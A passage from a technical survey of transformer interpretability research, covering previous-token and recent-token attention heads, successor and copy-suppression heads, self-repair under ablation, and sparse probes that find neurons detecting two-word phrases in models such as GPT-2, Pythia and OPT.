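A search for previous-token heads would find the head with 0.74 but might miss the one with 0.32, even though removing one query subcomponent makes attention uniform in all three heads.

### Recent-token attention in layer 1

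L1H1 gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token on average, more than any other head in the model. Several other heads, including some in the same layer, also give a substantial share of their attention to the previous token.

In layer 1, the query subcomponent q:316 and the key subcomponent k:329 have the largest weights in their matrices. q:316 is in use on 96.7% of tokens and k:329 on 99.8%. Both have their largest weights in L1H1 but also substantial weights in other heads. In several heads, their interaction is strongest at small offsets and weak or negative at larger ones. Bushnaq and colleagues describe this pattern as previous-token or, more generally, recent-token behaviour.

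To test this causally, they removed query subcomponents one at a time and measured the average attention at each offset. Removing q:316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that otherwise attended there strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect. However, the comparison favours q:316 because most of the others are active on only a fraction of tokens, so removing them could hardly change an average over all tokens.

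A more specific test leaves q:316 in place and subtracts only its interaction with k:329 from the scores. On individual prompts, this eliminated attention to the recent past in all the heads where it had been strong or moderate. This is good evidence that the pair produces the pattern in several heads. But both tests measure only attention, so they do not show how much the model's predictions depend on the pattern.

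The heads may share a subcomponent because they all read the same direction in the residual stream. As in Gemma, a head that attends by position has to read something that all the token vectors have in common, and the residual stream may have one main direction of this kind. If so, VPD will tend to describe the heads' queries with one subcomponent, because its training penalises the number of subcomponents in use, and six that are always active together are penalised more than one. On this reading, q:316 shows that the heads take their queries from the same source, but not that they depend on one another. Bushnaq and colleagues do not test this explanation.

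### What the different heads copy

If several heads attend to the same token, they could all copy the same information from it, or each could copy a different part. A single head in this model can move at most 128 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, so five heads that read separate subspaces could move up to 640.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the subspaces that the heads' OV circuits read from and write to. They left out L1H4, the only head in the layer with little sign of previous-token attention. They gave more weight to directions in which the model's activations vary, and compared each similarity with the value expected for random matrices. The subspaces that the heads read from were about as similar as random ones or slightly less similar, while those they write to were about as similar or slightly more similar.

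These differences are small, and Bushnaq and colleagues call the effects very weak. They suggest that the heads read mostly different parts of the previous token, which would let the layer copy more of it than one head could. The heads may also be slightly redundant, since the OV matrices of L1H1 and L1H2 are more similar than chance would predict, even though the two heads seem to write to quite different subspaces. If the heads do copy different parts, removing L1H1 would delete some of the information about the previous token, which would not happen if the heads were interchangeable.

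### Attention to syntax boundaries

About 40% of L1H1's attention goes to tokens other than the previous one. Some of this attention comes from the same query subcomponent, q:316, interacting with a different key subcomponent, k:119. k:119 is important on 16% of tokens, mainly punctuation, brackets and line breaks, but also some common words such as "the" and "and".

Because q:316 is nearly always active, the key determines which behaviour results. If the query's strength is roughly constant, the two interactions contribute

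s^h(j) ≈ f^h(Δ) + b_j g^h(Δ)

to the score of position j, where f^h comes from k:329 and favours recent tokens, g^h comes from k:119, and b_j is large only if token j is a boundary. The k:119 interaction is generally strongest at larger offsets, but its range differs between heads. L1H0 and L1H5 attend to boundaries a few tokens back, and L1H4 to boundaries much further back. L1H2 attends to them only weakly and only when they are very recent. In L1H1, the interaction seems to make boundary tokens attend more to themselves.

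The query subcomponent q:316 serves both previous-token attention and attention to boundaries, so removing it removes both. This is another reason to prefer the test that subtracts only the interaction between q:316 and k:329.

The web version traces both interactions to a prediction. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. At "v", q:316 is layer 1's only important query subcomponent. The layer attends to the comma through k:329 alone, and to the opening bracket, three tokens back, through both k:329 and k:119. Some of the value subcomponents at the opening bracket respond specifically to angle brackets. When Braun and colleagues removed the layer's important output subcomponents at "v", the probability of ">" fell to 0.015.

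The drop shows that the prediction depends on what layer 1 writes, but it doesn't show which head supplied it. Layer 2 also attends to the opening bracket, partly because of what layer 1 has written, and removing layer 2's output subcomponents lowers the probability to 0.02.

Other behaviours in the layer are concentrated in fewer heads. The query subcomponent q:308 responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". It interacts with one key for "it" and another mainly for "there" to detect phrases like "it is" and "there are", though the "it" detector sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. These interactions are strongest in L1H3 and weaker in L1H5, and q:308 has negligible weight in the other heads. A researcher could therefore find most of this mechanism by studying L1H3 alone, but would miss much of the recent-token attention by studying only L1H1.

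### Heads with several functions in other models

Like L1H1, other heads can have more than one function. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* classifies L11H14 in Pythia 410M as a head that attends to the first token, because that is its strongest pattern. This label omits that the head also attends to the tokens an induction head would select. Removing this head alone halves the model's accuracy on an induction task.

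*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) splits the W_QK of each such head into its singular directions. Each direction pairs something the head reads at the current token with something it reads at the attended token, and the attention score is the sum over all the pairs. For a given prompt, the paper's method, ACC++, looks for a small set of contributions from earlier components whose removal would make the head stop attending to a particular token.

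Franco and colleagues applied ACC++ to prompts in which the model has to name the indirect object, such as "Mary" in the example with John and Mary. In GPT-2 small, the circuit depended strongly on which name came first. Heads received different signals in different types of prompt, although most signals used only one singular direction. When the prompts were translated into other languages, the model reused many components, but the signals were often specific to a language.

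This supports half of the superposition hypothesis, that one head can have several functions. It does not test the other half, that one function can span several heads, because ACC++ decomposes each head separately, so a direction shared by six heads would appear as six unrelated directions.

The case for dedicated previous-token heads is stronger in some larger models. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* ranks heads by selectivity, which compares attention to the previous token with attention to other positions. The table shows how many heads in each of three models have a selectivity of at least 100. OLMoE 1B-7B has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token.

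| Model | Heads in total | Previous-token heads | Two most selective heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 8 | L3H5 (98 million), L6H3 (1.1 million) |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 9 | L11H10 (10,477), L0H5 (654) |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 256 | 8 | L8H10 (5,178), L0H1 (2,369) |

The formula printed in the paper compares the head with uniform attention, which would limit selectivity to about 255 in a text of 256 tokens. The published values are much larger, which only makes sense if the comparison is with the attention the head gives to other positions. A head would then reach a selectivity of 100 in such a text by giving the previous token only about 28% of its attention, and a head that gave it 60%, like L1H1, would score nearly 400. Most heads in the count could therefore have other functions. L3H5 in Pythia 1B could hardly have another attention pattern, since its selectivity implies that it gives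 the previous token nearly all its attention.

Smaller models also have one extreme head each. The most selective previous-token heads are L6H9 (selectivity 27,776) in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2-type model, L3H2 (81,792) in Pythia 160M, and L5H2 (23,634) in Pythia 410M.

Heads in different layers, such as L3H5 and L6H3, cannot share a subcomponent in the way Bushnaq and colleagues found, because each subcomponent belongs to one matrix in one layer. However, Pythia 1B also has a less selective previous-token head, L3H6, in the same layer as L3H5. OLMo 1B has two previous-token heads in layer 0, and OLMoE has two in layer 8. These pairs would be good places to look for a shared query in larger models.

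*Spectral Probe-Circuits* also set the outputs of the whole group of 8 or 9 heads in each model to zero. Accuracy on an induction task with random tokens fell from 4.05% to 0 in Pythia 1B, from 1.00% to 0 in OLMo 1B, and from 4.80% to 0.30% in OLMoE. The models could barely do the task even before this, which limits what these drops can show. The controls, in which the author removed randomly chosen heads, are also hard to interpret. Their values are identical to those of the controls for a separate test on induction heads, although the two tests removed different numbers of heads from different layers. In OLMoE, removing random heads lowered accuracy to 1.30%.

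### The case for treating a head as a unit

Heads that share a query subcomponent share a set of weights, but each head applies its own softmax and computes its own attention pattern. The softmax normalises scores only within a head, so the same contribution can dominate the attention in one head and make little difference in another. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore standardise interaction strengths within each head before comparing them.

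A head's limited rank also gives it an identity of its own. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, tested whether the subspaces of individual heads reveal which heads work together. Their measure compares the subspace that one head writes to with the subspace that a later head reads for its queries, keys or values:

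PK = Σ_m cos² θ_m

The angles θ_m measure how closely the two subspaces line up. In GPT-2 small, where heads have 64 dimensions, PK runs from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 64 for identical ones. Two random subspaces would have a PK of about 64²/768, or 5.3.

Yamagiwa and colleagues scored the connections between heads without running the model on any text. They found high scores between the previous-token heads L4H11 and L5H6 and the keys of induction heads. In a two-layer model without MLPs, the only high scores for keys linked two previous-token heads to the strongest induction head. The standard account of the induction circuit predicts these connections, and a comparison of whole heads would be unlikely to recover them so clearly if the boundaries between heads had nothing to do with function. The scores do not rule out that heads in one layer share previous-token attention, though,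 because two such heads could both feed the same induction head.

Interventions on single heads also support treating the head as a unit. When Li removed the directional part of the rotation from one head at a time in Pythia-410m, the removal had the largest effect in L5H2 and almost none in most other heads. A mechanism spread evenly over a layer would be unlikely to give such a concentrated result. But a large effect from one head is compatible with unequal sharing, in which one head contributes most and others in its layer contribute less.

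The Goodfire result challenges the view that a previous-token head works on its own more than it challenges the use of the head as a unit of analysis. In the QK circuit, the shared query and key explain why several heads attend to recent tokens, which studying L1H1 alone could not reveal. In the OV circuit, the heads seem to copy mostly different information, so it still makes sense to study what each one writes.

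It is unknown how far this applies to other models. Bushnaq and colleagues analysed attention in detail in only one layer of one small model. That layer uses only 848 subcomponents, compared with 1,943 to 3,709 in each of the others, so it may not be typical even of this model. Small models also have few heads per layer, which might lead to more sharing than in a large model. Query and key subcomponents generally have some weight in every head, but this alone is weak evidence of sharing, since a small weight may have no effect on attention. A more direct test would subtract the q:316 and k:329 interaction from L1H1 alone, then from the other heads alone, and compare how much each change harms performance on a task such as induction.

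## Heads recognised by what they write: successor heads and copy suppression

Researchers identify successor heads and copy-suppression heads by how they change the logits. A successor head raises the logit of the next item in a sequence, so attending to "Monday" makes "Tuesday" more likely. A copy-suppression head lowers the logit of the token it attends to. Researchers can start the search for either kind from the OV weights, before running the model on any text. By contrast, they identify a previous-token head by where it attends, and its OV circuit may write almost anything.

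### From "Monday" to "Tuesday"

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, computed the following matrix for every head in a range of models:

M = W_U W_OV MLP_0(W_E)

This is the matrix from Elhage and colleagues' eigenvalue test for copying, except that the token embeddings first pass through the first layer's MLP. Later layers seem to read a token's identity mostly from that MLP's output. When McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) deleted the original embedding from GPT-2 small's residual stream just after this MLP in *Copy Suppression*, the loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

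A copying head has its large entries on the diagonal of M. A successor head has its large entries one row below the diagonal if the tokens are in sequence order.

Gould and colleagues scored heads on eight sequences: the numbers 1 to 200, number words, ordinal words such as "first", days, months, abbreviated days, abbreviated months, and letters. A head increments "Monday" if, among all the days, "Tuesday" has the highest value in the column for "Monday". The head's successor score is the share of tokens it increments, and a head that scores above one half counts as a successor head.

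The test is lenient in two ways. "Tuesday" only has to score higher than the other days, not the rest of the vocabulary. Numbers also make up about two thirds of the list, if each item counts once, so a head could pass by getting only the numbers right.

Heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters passed the test for successor heads, though GPT-2 Large had none. These heads can be rare within a model. In Pythia-1.4B, L12H0 scored eight times as high as the next head. The first-layer MLP does not do the incrementing. When Gould and colleagues decoded its output directly, they got the successor less than 1% of the time and mostly got words that commonly follow the input, such as "morning" after "Sunday".

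### What the sequences have in common

One matrix can increment days, months and numbers if the model represents their places in the sequence in a similar way. Gould and colleagues proposed that the MLP's output for a token is a sum of two parts, one for its place and one for the kind of sequence:

MLP_0("February") ≈ v_second + v_month

They trained two linear maps, one to extract a token's place in its sequence and one to extract which sequence it belongs to, then recombined parts from different tokens. Combining the place of "III" with the sequence of "Monday" gave "Wednesday", although the training data contained no Roman numerals. "I", "V" and "X" failed because they are also letters. For example, "I" came out as 9, its place in the alphabet.

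On held-out pairs from the original sequences, the recombined vectors always decoded to the right token. But when Gould and colleagues passed them through the successor head, accuracy was 90%, and only 12.5% for Roman numerals. So the head must also respond to something the two maps do not separate cleanly.

In a sparse autoencoder trained on the MLP's outputs in Pythia-1.4B, the feature that mattered most for incrementing a number was often the same for numbers with the same last digit, such as 3, 23 and 93. Gould and colleagues call these mod-10 features and write f_7 for the one that marks a 7. On average, 58.5% of the numbers with a given last digit shared the same most important feature. A linear classifier trained only on numerals found similar directions, and it correctly predicted each item's position in its sequence, modulo 10, for 94 out of 102 words and Roman numerals.

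Editing the features changes what the head writes. The vector

MLP_0("fifth") − k f_5 + k f_7

with k chosen to match the strength of f_5 in "fifth", should act like "seventh". The successor head did turn it into "eighth". For shifts to a higher digit, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months.

Shifts to a lower digit mostly failed. Changing the 5 in "35" to a 3 made the head favour 43 over the thirties. Successor heads generally favour larger numbers over smaller ones, and the mod-10 features lack this bias, so the bias must come from other information. Steering with these features also failed for days and letters, so they explain a large part of how the head handles numbers but not how it maps "Monday" to "Tuesday".

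### Successor heads in ordinary text

Gould and colleagues next tested L12H0 on 128 random passages from the Pile, a text collection used to train the Pythia models. They replaced the head's direct contribution to the logits with its average and recorded where the model's predictions got worse.

The head provided 38.2% of its benefit when the next token was the successor of a token it attended to. It also helped with copying, with numbers that were larger than an earlier number but not its successor, and with acronyms, such as predicting "MR" after "Medical Research Council Technology (". The remaining 28.7% of the benefit fell into none of these categories.

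The unexplained remainder is larger when later layers are allowed to respond to the ablation. Successorship then accounted for 27% of the benefit, and all four categories together accounted for at most 54%. The categories are also loosely defined, since a case counts as copying whenever the next token is among the five tokens the head attends to most.

Numbered lists gave a clearer result. In 64 prompts where the model had to continue a list, such as one that had reached "(A)", removing L12H0's direct contribution lowered the correct logit more than removing any other head's. The model may still be able to continue lists without L12H0.

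*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* shows that a search for successor heads can go wrong when it uses attention instead of output. In this 2026 study, three models each chose the right next item for 76% to 81% of five-item sequences. The study then looked for heads that attend from the last item to itself, as a successor head would have to. The top candidates in OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B gave at least 78% of their attention to the current token. In Pythia 1B, the top candidate, L3H5, gave 7% to the current token and 91% to the previous one.

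L3H5 is the extreme previous-token head that *Spectral Probe-Circuits* found in the same model. It ranked first because it gives so little attention to any third position that even 7% is large by comparison. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* takes this as a sign that Pythia's successor mechanism has a different structure. A simpler explanation is that the search picked the wrong head. Gould and colleagues found high successor scores, even on Roman numerals, in every Pythia model they tested with at least 1 billion parameters.

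*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) also uses the name for an attention pattern. It calls heads "successor-like" if they attend from a character to the separator just before it, and does not claim that they increment anything.

### Inferring other functions from OV weights

The successor score needs only a list of token pairs, so the same method works for other relations. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, applied it to 20 relations in six models, the largest of which was Llama-3.1 70B. They used M = W_U W_OV W_E, without the first MLP. For a relation R, such as country to capital, a head's score is

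φ_R = share of pairs (s, t) for which t is among the k highest entries in column s

For most relations, k was 10, or 25 in the Llama models, which have a larger vocabulary. A head counted as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15%. This test is stricter than Gould and colleagues' in one respect, because the target has to rank near the top of the entire vocabulary. To find heads that suppress a relation, Elhelo and Geva took the lowest entries instead of the highest.

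They checked the scores against what the heads wrote when Llama-3.1 8B processed short prompts. For most relations the correlation was between 0.7 and 0.95, but for a word's last letter it was 0.67 when the head could attend only to the word itself and 0.36 when it could attend to the whole prompt.

They also removed the highest-scoring heads for a relation and tested the model on questions that need that relation. The table gives Pythia 12B's accuracy on these questions and on control tasks, which require other relations.

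| Relation | Full model | Without its heads | Without random heads | Control tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year to following year | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83, 0.79 |
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95, 0.88 |
| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |

The first row supports the account of successor heads in a large model. However, Elhelo and Geva removed up to 150 heads at a time, so the results show that the group matters but provide little evidence about any one head in it. In the third row, removing the heads also considerably reduced performance on other tasks.

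Analysing the weights also uncovers functions that circuit studies missed. In GPT-2 small, the method recovered the heads already known to copy or suppress names and found 25 more that perform similar operations. Every previously known head also had additional functions.

To search without a list of relations, Elhelo and Geva took the 30 tokens that each head's OV circuit amplifies most, collected the five highest-scoring outputs for each, and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. It described one for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. One head mapped periods of time to longer ones, such as day to month and month to year. In 80% of cases, human judges agreed with GPT-4o on whether there was a pattern.

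Yamagiwa and colleagues read tokens from the weights in another way. They project each token's unembedding vector onto the subspace that a head writes to, then rank the tokens by the length of the projection. This shows which tokens a head deals with but not whether it promotes or suppresses them, because a length has no sign.

All these methods work only when a head's function shows up as a relation between single tokens. They don't examine the QK circuit, and they find fewer patterns in early layers. Like the tests for copying, they can easily miss a previous-token head.

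### Copy suppression in GPT-2 small

Some heads mainly lower logits. Wang and colleagues found two in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of the correct name in prompts like the one about John and Mary, and Olsson and colleagues described heads in other models that suppress the continuation an induction head would predict. McDougall and colleagues later showed that one head, L10H7, does both as part of a more general behaviour.

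Given the phrase "All's fair in love and", the layers before L10H7 tend to predict a word that has already appeared, here "love". The residual stream at "and" therefore contains a component along u_love, the direction that raises the logit of "love". L10H7's query picks up this component, and the head attends back to "love". Its OV circuit then writes in roughly the opposite direction, −u_love.

If "love" had a logit of 6 and "war" one of 5, with no other candidates, "love" would have a probability of 0.73. Lowering the logit of "love" by 2 would give "war" a probability of 0.73 instead.

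McDougall and colleagues first checked where L10H7 is useful on a replica of GPT-2's training text. Half of the head's benefit came from the 5% of predictions it affected most. In 80% of a sample of these, all three steps were present: an earlier layer predicted a token from the context, the head attended to that token, and the head lowered the token's logit.

They then used the weights to test the two halves of the head. For the OV circuit, they used the same matrix as Gould and colleagues. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending fully to the token made its own logit one of the ten that fell most. The exceptions were often function words such as "of" and "the". There is little reason to suppress these words, because seeing one once does not make it more likely to appear again.

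For the QK circuit, they computed

W_U W_QK MLP_0(W_E)

The matrix's rows stand for the token the model is predicting at the current position, and its columns for the token at the attended position. The largest entry was on the diagonal in 95.7% of rows, so a predicted token usually matches its own earlier appearance best. McDougall and colleagues tested whether the head simply matches identical tokens, which was possible because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. When they replaced the prediction with the representation of a token actually present, the match became much weaker. The head therefore attends to earlier copies of the token the model is predicting, whereas a duplicate-token head attends to earlier copies of the current token.

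### How much of L10H7 the account covers

To measure what the account leaves out, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else the head does. They kept its output only from those attended tokens that the model was predicting most strongly (the top 5%), and replaced the rest with averages. From each remaining output, they kept only the part that lowers the attended token's own logit. They then compared the damage with that from replacing the head's whole direct contribution with its average:

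effect explained = 1 − D_kept / D_removed

D is the average KL divergence, which measures how far the altered predictions are from the original ones. Restricting both the attended tokens and the output preserved 76.9%. Restricting only the attended tokens preserved 95.2%, and restricting only the output preserved 81.1%, so most of the loss comes from the output side. Part of that loss is the suppression of related words. For example, after "prisons", the head may suppress "prison" even more strongly than "prisons" itself.

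The 76.9% figure depends on the measure. Copy suppression explains 82% of the average change in loss, but only 45% of the absolute change at each token. The head raises the loss on almost as many tokens as it lowers it, and these effects partly cancel in the average. Many other heads in the last three layers also kept more than half of their effect when McDougall and colleagues restricted only the attended tokens or only the output, so a high percentage on either test is not enough to identify a copy suppressor. L10H7 still had the highest score on the combined test.

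The ablation also takes the head's attention weights as given, so it does not test whether the prediction of a token explains how strongly the head attends to it. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention using only the predicted tokens' directions in the query, they preserved 25% of the head's effect. Adding related words and fitting two correction factors for every token in the vocabulary raised this to 61%. In most of the worst failures, the real head was attending to a capitalised word. Researchers therefore understand what L10H7 writes much better than why it attends to particular tokens.

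### Copy suppression in other models

The QK test picked out two of the three most negative heads in GPT-2 Medium, and McDougall and colleagues found weaker examples in Pythia models. In the John and Mary prompt, L10H7 works against the right answer by suppressing "Mary", which it attends to because the model is about to predict it. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found that L19H1 in GPT-2 Medium instead attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit. This head contributed more than any other to the model's preference for the correct name.

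*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) finds heads of this helpful kind in three models, with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. In each trained model, it selects the head that most weakened the preference for the correct name when replaced by an average. These heads gave the second mention of the repeated name 93%, 34% and 53% of their attention, respectively. During training, they first copied the repeated name, which was harmful, and later suppressed it.

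This order of events fits one of McDougall and colleagues' guesses about why such heads form, which is that they correct earlier heads that copy too readily. It does not rule out another guess, that they keep the model from becoming overconfident.

In very small models, a suppressing head can form without a prediction to correct. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes one that attends to the same tokens as the copying head and only slightly adjusts the result. Because both heads are in the same layer, the suppressing head cannot read the copying head's output. This is not copy suppression by McDougall and colleagues' definition, which requires the head to respond to a prediction.

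Copy suppression can also be mistaken for factual recall. When a prompt contains a false statement, some heads favour the true answer over the one in the prompt. Campregher et al. conclude in *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* that these heads suppress copying in general, because strengthening them can also inhibit correct facts.

### Self-repair

L10H7 makes it harder to find out what other heads do by ablating them. Suppose an earlier head raises the logit of "Mary" by 3 and L10H7 lowers it by 1 in response. Removing the earlier head takes away the 3, but L10H7 then has nothing to suppress, so the logit falls by only 2. Someone who measured only the output would underestimate the earlier head's effect by a third. Researchers use the term self-repair when later parts of a model make up for some of what an ablation removes.

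McDougall and colleagues removed the three main name mover heads in GPT-2 small, which copy "Mary" to the output, and measured how much later heads compensated. L10H7 and a second negative head, L11H10, accounted for 39% of the compensation. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which attend less to a name when the name movers have already copied it. With the name movers removed, the backup heads attend to the name and copy it themselves.

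The negative heads also compensate for each other. When L10H7 is missing, the prediction it would have lowered stays high, and L11H10 suppresses it more. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared weights and found a high score for the connection from L10H7's output to L11H10's queries, which is consistent with this.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect on ordinary text in several model families. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output on an unrelated text and computed

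self-repair = change in the correct logit − change in the head's direct effect

In the example above, this is −2 − (−3) = 1. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the model overcompensated and predicted the right token more strongly without the head.

Part of the repair needs no other head or neuron. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller factor S′ and everything that remains counts for more:

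change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the correct logit is 15, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the number as a rough indication.

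Some neurons in the last MLP also contribute to the repair. They partly cancel what an earlier head writes, and they cancel less when that head is removed. A few neurons usually do much of the repair, but which ones varies with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens tested.

Ablation can still identify the most important heads despite self-repair, because a few heads usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out if the measured effect shrinks by a third. Small effects are harder to interpret, as are comparisons between heads with similar effects. Rushing and Nanda recommend holding the scale factor fixed during an ablation and not replacing a head's output with zero, which changes the length of the residual stream most. Gould and colleagues' measure of L12H0's direct contribution avoids repair by later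 layers, but it also leaves out any effect the head has through those layers.

Rushing and Nanda observe informally that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to undergo self-repair. Their formula could not show whether this is true of previous-token heads, because it measures the repair of direct effects on the logits, and a previous-token head works mainly through the heads that read its output.

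## Neurons that together recognise a two-word phrase

MLP neurons, like attention heads, can read the output of a previous-token head. This lets them recognise a phrase such as "social security", which has a meaning that its words lack separately. The head copies the identity of "social" to the position of "security", where a neuron can detect that both words are present.

### Why one neuron may not be enough

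Let f_1 be 1 if the previous-token mark is "social" and 0 otherwise, and let f_2 be 1 if the current token is "security". With a bias of −1.5, as in the earlier example of a conjunction, a neuron that reads both has the activation

a = ReLU(f_1 + f_2 − 1.5)

The value is 0.5 after "social security" and 0 after "national security" or "social media". It is also 0 after "security social", because the mark has its own directions in the residual stream.

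*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) proposes that early neurons detect phrases in this way, but that there are too many phrases for each to have its own neuron. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs. Even if only one pair in a thousand were a useful phrase, there would be 2.5 million phrases, while a layer of Pythia 1B has 8,192 neurons.

One neuron can detect several phrases, but it then responds to some wrong ones as well. Suppose the neuron also reads the mark "prime" and the token "factors", so that it detects "prime factors" too. It now responds to "social factors" and "prime security", since each of these also adds up to 2. Different weights cannot fix this, because the two correct phrases contain the same four words as the two mixed ones. The sums for the correct pair therefore have the same total as the sums for the mixed pair,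 so the correct phrases cannot both exceed the threshold while the mixed ones both stay below it.

Several such neurons can be accurate together. In the table, three neurons each respond to "social security" and to one other phrase. When active, each adds one unit to the residual stream along a shared direction.

| Phrase | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
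| prime factors | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| blood pressure | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| credit card | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| social factors | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A later neuron that reads this direction with a bias of −1.5 is active only after "social security". The method works well for phrases because only one two-word phrase can end at any position, so "prime factors" and "blood pressure" never occur together and add up to 2. Gurnee and colleagues give this as a reason to expect superposition here.

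If three neurons together recognised each phrase, and no two phrases shared more than one neuron, the 8,192 neurons could in principle recognise about 11 million phrases. But each neuron would have to respond to about 4,000 phrases, along with many mixtures of their words, so the practical limit must be much lower.

### Finding the neurons with sparse probes

A probe is a classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property of the text. The model itself does not change. Gurnee and colleagues used k-sparse probes, which can read at most k neurons:

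p = σ(β_0 + β_1 a_1 + … + β_k a_k)

Here a_1 to a_k are the neurons' activations, the β values are trained weights, and σ turns the sum into a probability. Gurnee and colleagues could not try every possible group of neurons, so they first kept those whose average activation differed most between texts with and without the property, then searched among them.

They trained probes for more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and between 12,288 and 524,288 neurons. The properties included 21 compound words, such as "social security", "prime factors" and "blood pressure". For each compound word, they collected 2,000 short passages ending in it, 4,000 in which a different word followed its first word, and 4,000 in which a different word preceded its second. A probe that recognised only one of the two words would therefore do badly.

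Many single neurons passed this test almost perfectly. But on a wider range of text, these neurons also responded to many unrelated sequences. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of Pythia-70M, for example, is active on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

For "social security", Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in the same layer that resemble those in the table. Each was mostly inactive when only one of the two words was present, but other inputs could activate it more strongly than the phrase did. The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed.

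In layers 1 to 4 of Pythia 1B, the probes' error on compound words fell steadily as the number of neurons they could read (k) increased, then levelled off. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the levelling-off point might show how many neurons the model uses for a phrase. This is only a rough guide, because the probes had to distinguish the phrase from a few kinds of near miss, whereas the model has to distinguish it from everything else. Each of the 50 best neurons in a layer also did well on its own, so the true group could be much larger than three.

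The published averages cover all the properties, not just compound words. The F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier, rose from 0.83 with one neuron to 0.88 with three and 0.90 with eight. Eight randomly chosen neurons reached 0.76, so a fairly good probe is weak evidence that its neurons are specially related to the property.

A probe can also improve as k increases for reasons other than superposition. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for different sports, and a probe for athletes in general could combine them even if each had only one function. For compound words, they offer two further pieces of evidence. Individual neurons predicted the phrases better than random directions in the same layer, which suggests that neurons are meaningful units here. The early layers also have the kind of weights that superposition should produce.

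That expectation comes from a simple construction. Place n features at equal angles on a circle of radius α, and suppose that only one is present at a time. To recover that feature with a strength of 1 and all the others with 0, a layer of ReLU neurons needs

α² = 1 / (1 − cos(2π/n)) and b = 1 − α²

With 5 features, α² is 1.4 and the bias b is −0.4. With 20, α² is 20.4 and the bias is −19.4. Denser packing therefore requires larger input weights and more negative biases, and Gurnee and colleagues found this combination mostly in the first quarter of the layers. They caution that the construction has one neuron per feature, so it describes crowding in the residual stream and only suggests crowding among neurons. They also caution that something else might explain the weights.

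*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) extends the compound-word test to 1,500 phrases and applies it to both neurons and the units of transcoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to imitate an MLP with few active units. It measures the probe's accuracy and how many of a unit's ten strongest activations contain the phrase. The second measure would identify a neuron like neuron 111, which can do well on probe accuracy while responding mainly to something else.

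### Neurons that detect single tokens

Some neurons are much more selective. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) studied OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Most of the analysis relied only on whether each neuron was active at each token, which is clear-cut in OPT because its neurons use the ReLU.

They counted a neuron as a token detector if, for some set of at most five tokens, it was active at least 95% of the time that any of them appeared, and these tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, most of which responded to variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". No layer of this model had detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but each layer covered mostly new ones, and together the layers covered more than 10,000.

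Through its output weights, one "weather" neuron raises the logits of "patterns" and "conditions", which often come next, and lowers the logit of "weather" itself. More than 80% of the token detectors write a vector that points away from the tokens that activate them. Voita and colleagues conclude that the model actively removes the current token's identity while predicting the next one. They inferred this from the weights without ablating the neurons, so they did not measure how much the model's predictions depend on this removal.

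They also looked for neurons that detect three-token sequences, and found more of them in larger models. The number of sequences with a detector rose sharply at 30 billion parameters. They used a looser criterion for this search, allowing up to 50 sequences per neuron. A neuron that responds to one rare token, whatever comes before it, could meet this criterion if the token appeared in few contexts in their data.

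These selective neurons are compatible with the overlapping ones in Pythia. There are far fewer tokens than phrases, so a large model can reserve neurons for some tokens, and the largest OPT model is almost ten times the size of the largest Pythia model that Gurnee and colleagues studied. The architecture also matters, since OPT-350M, which applies layer normalisation at a different point from the other OPT models, did not show the same selectivity.

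### What a successful probe leaves open

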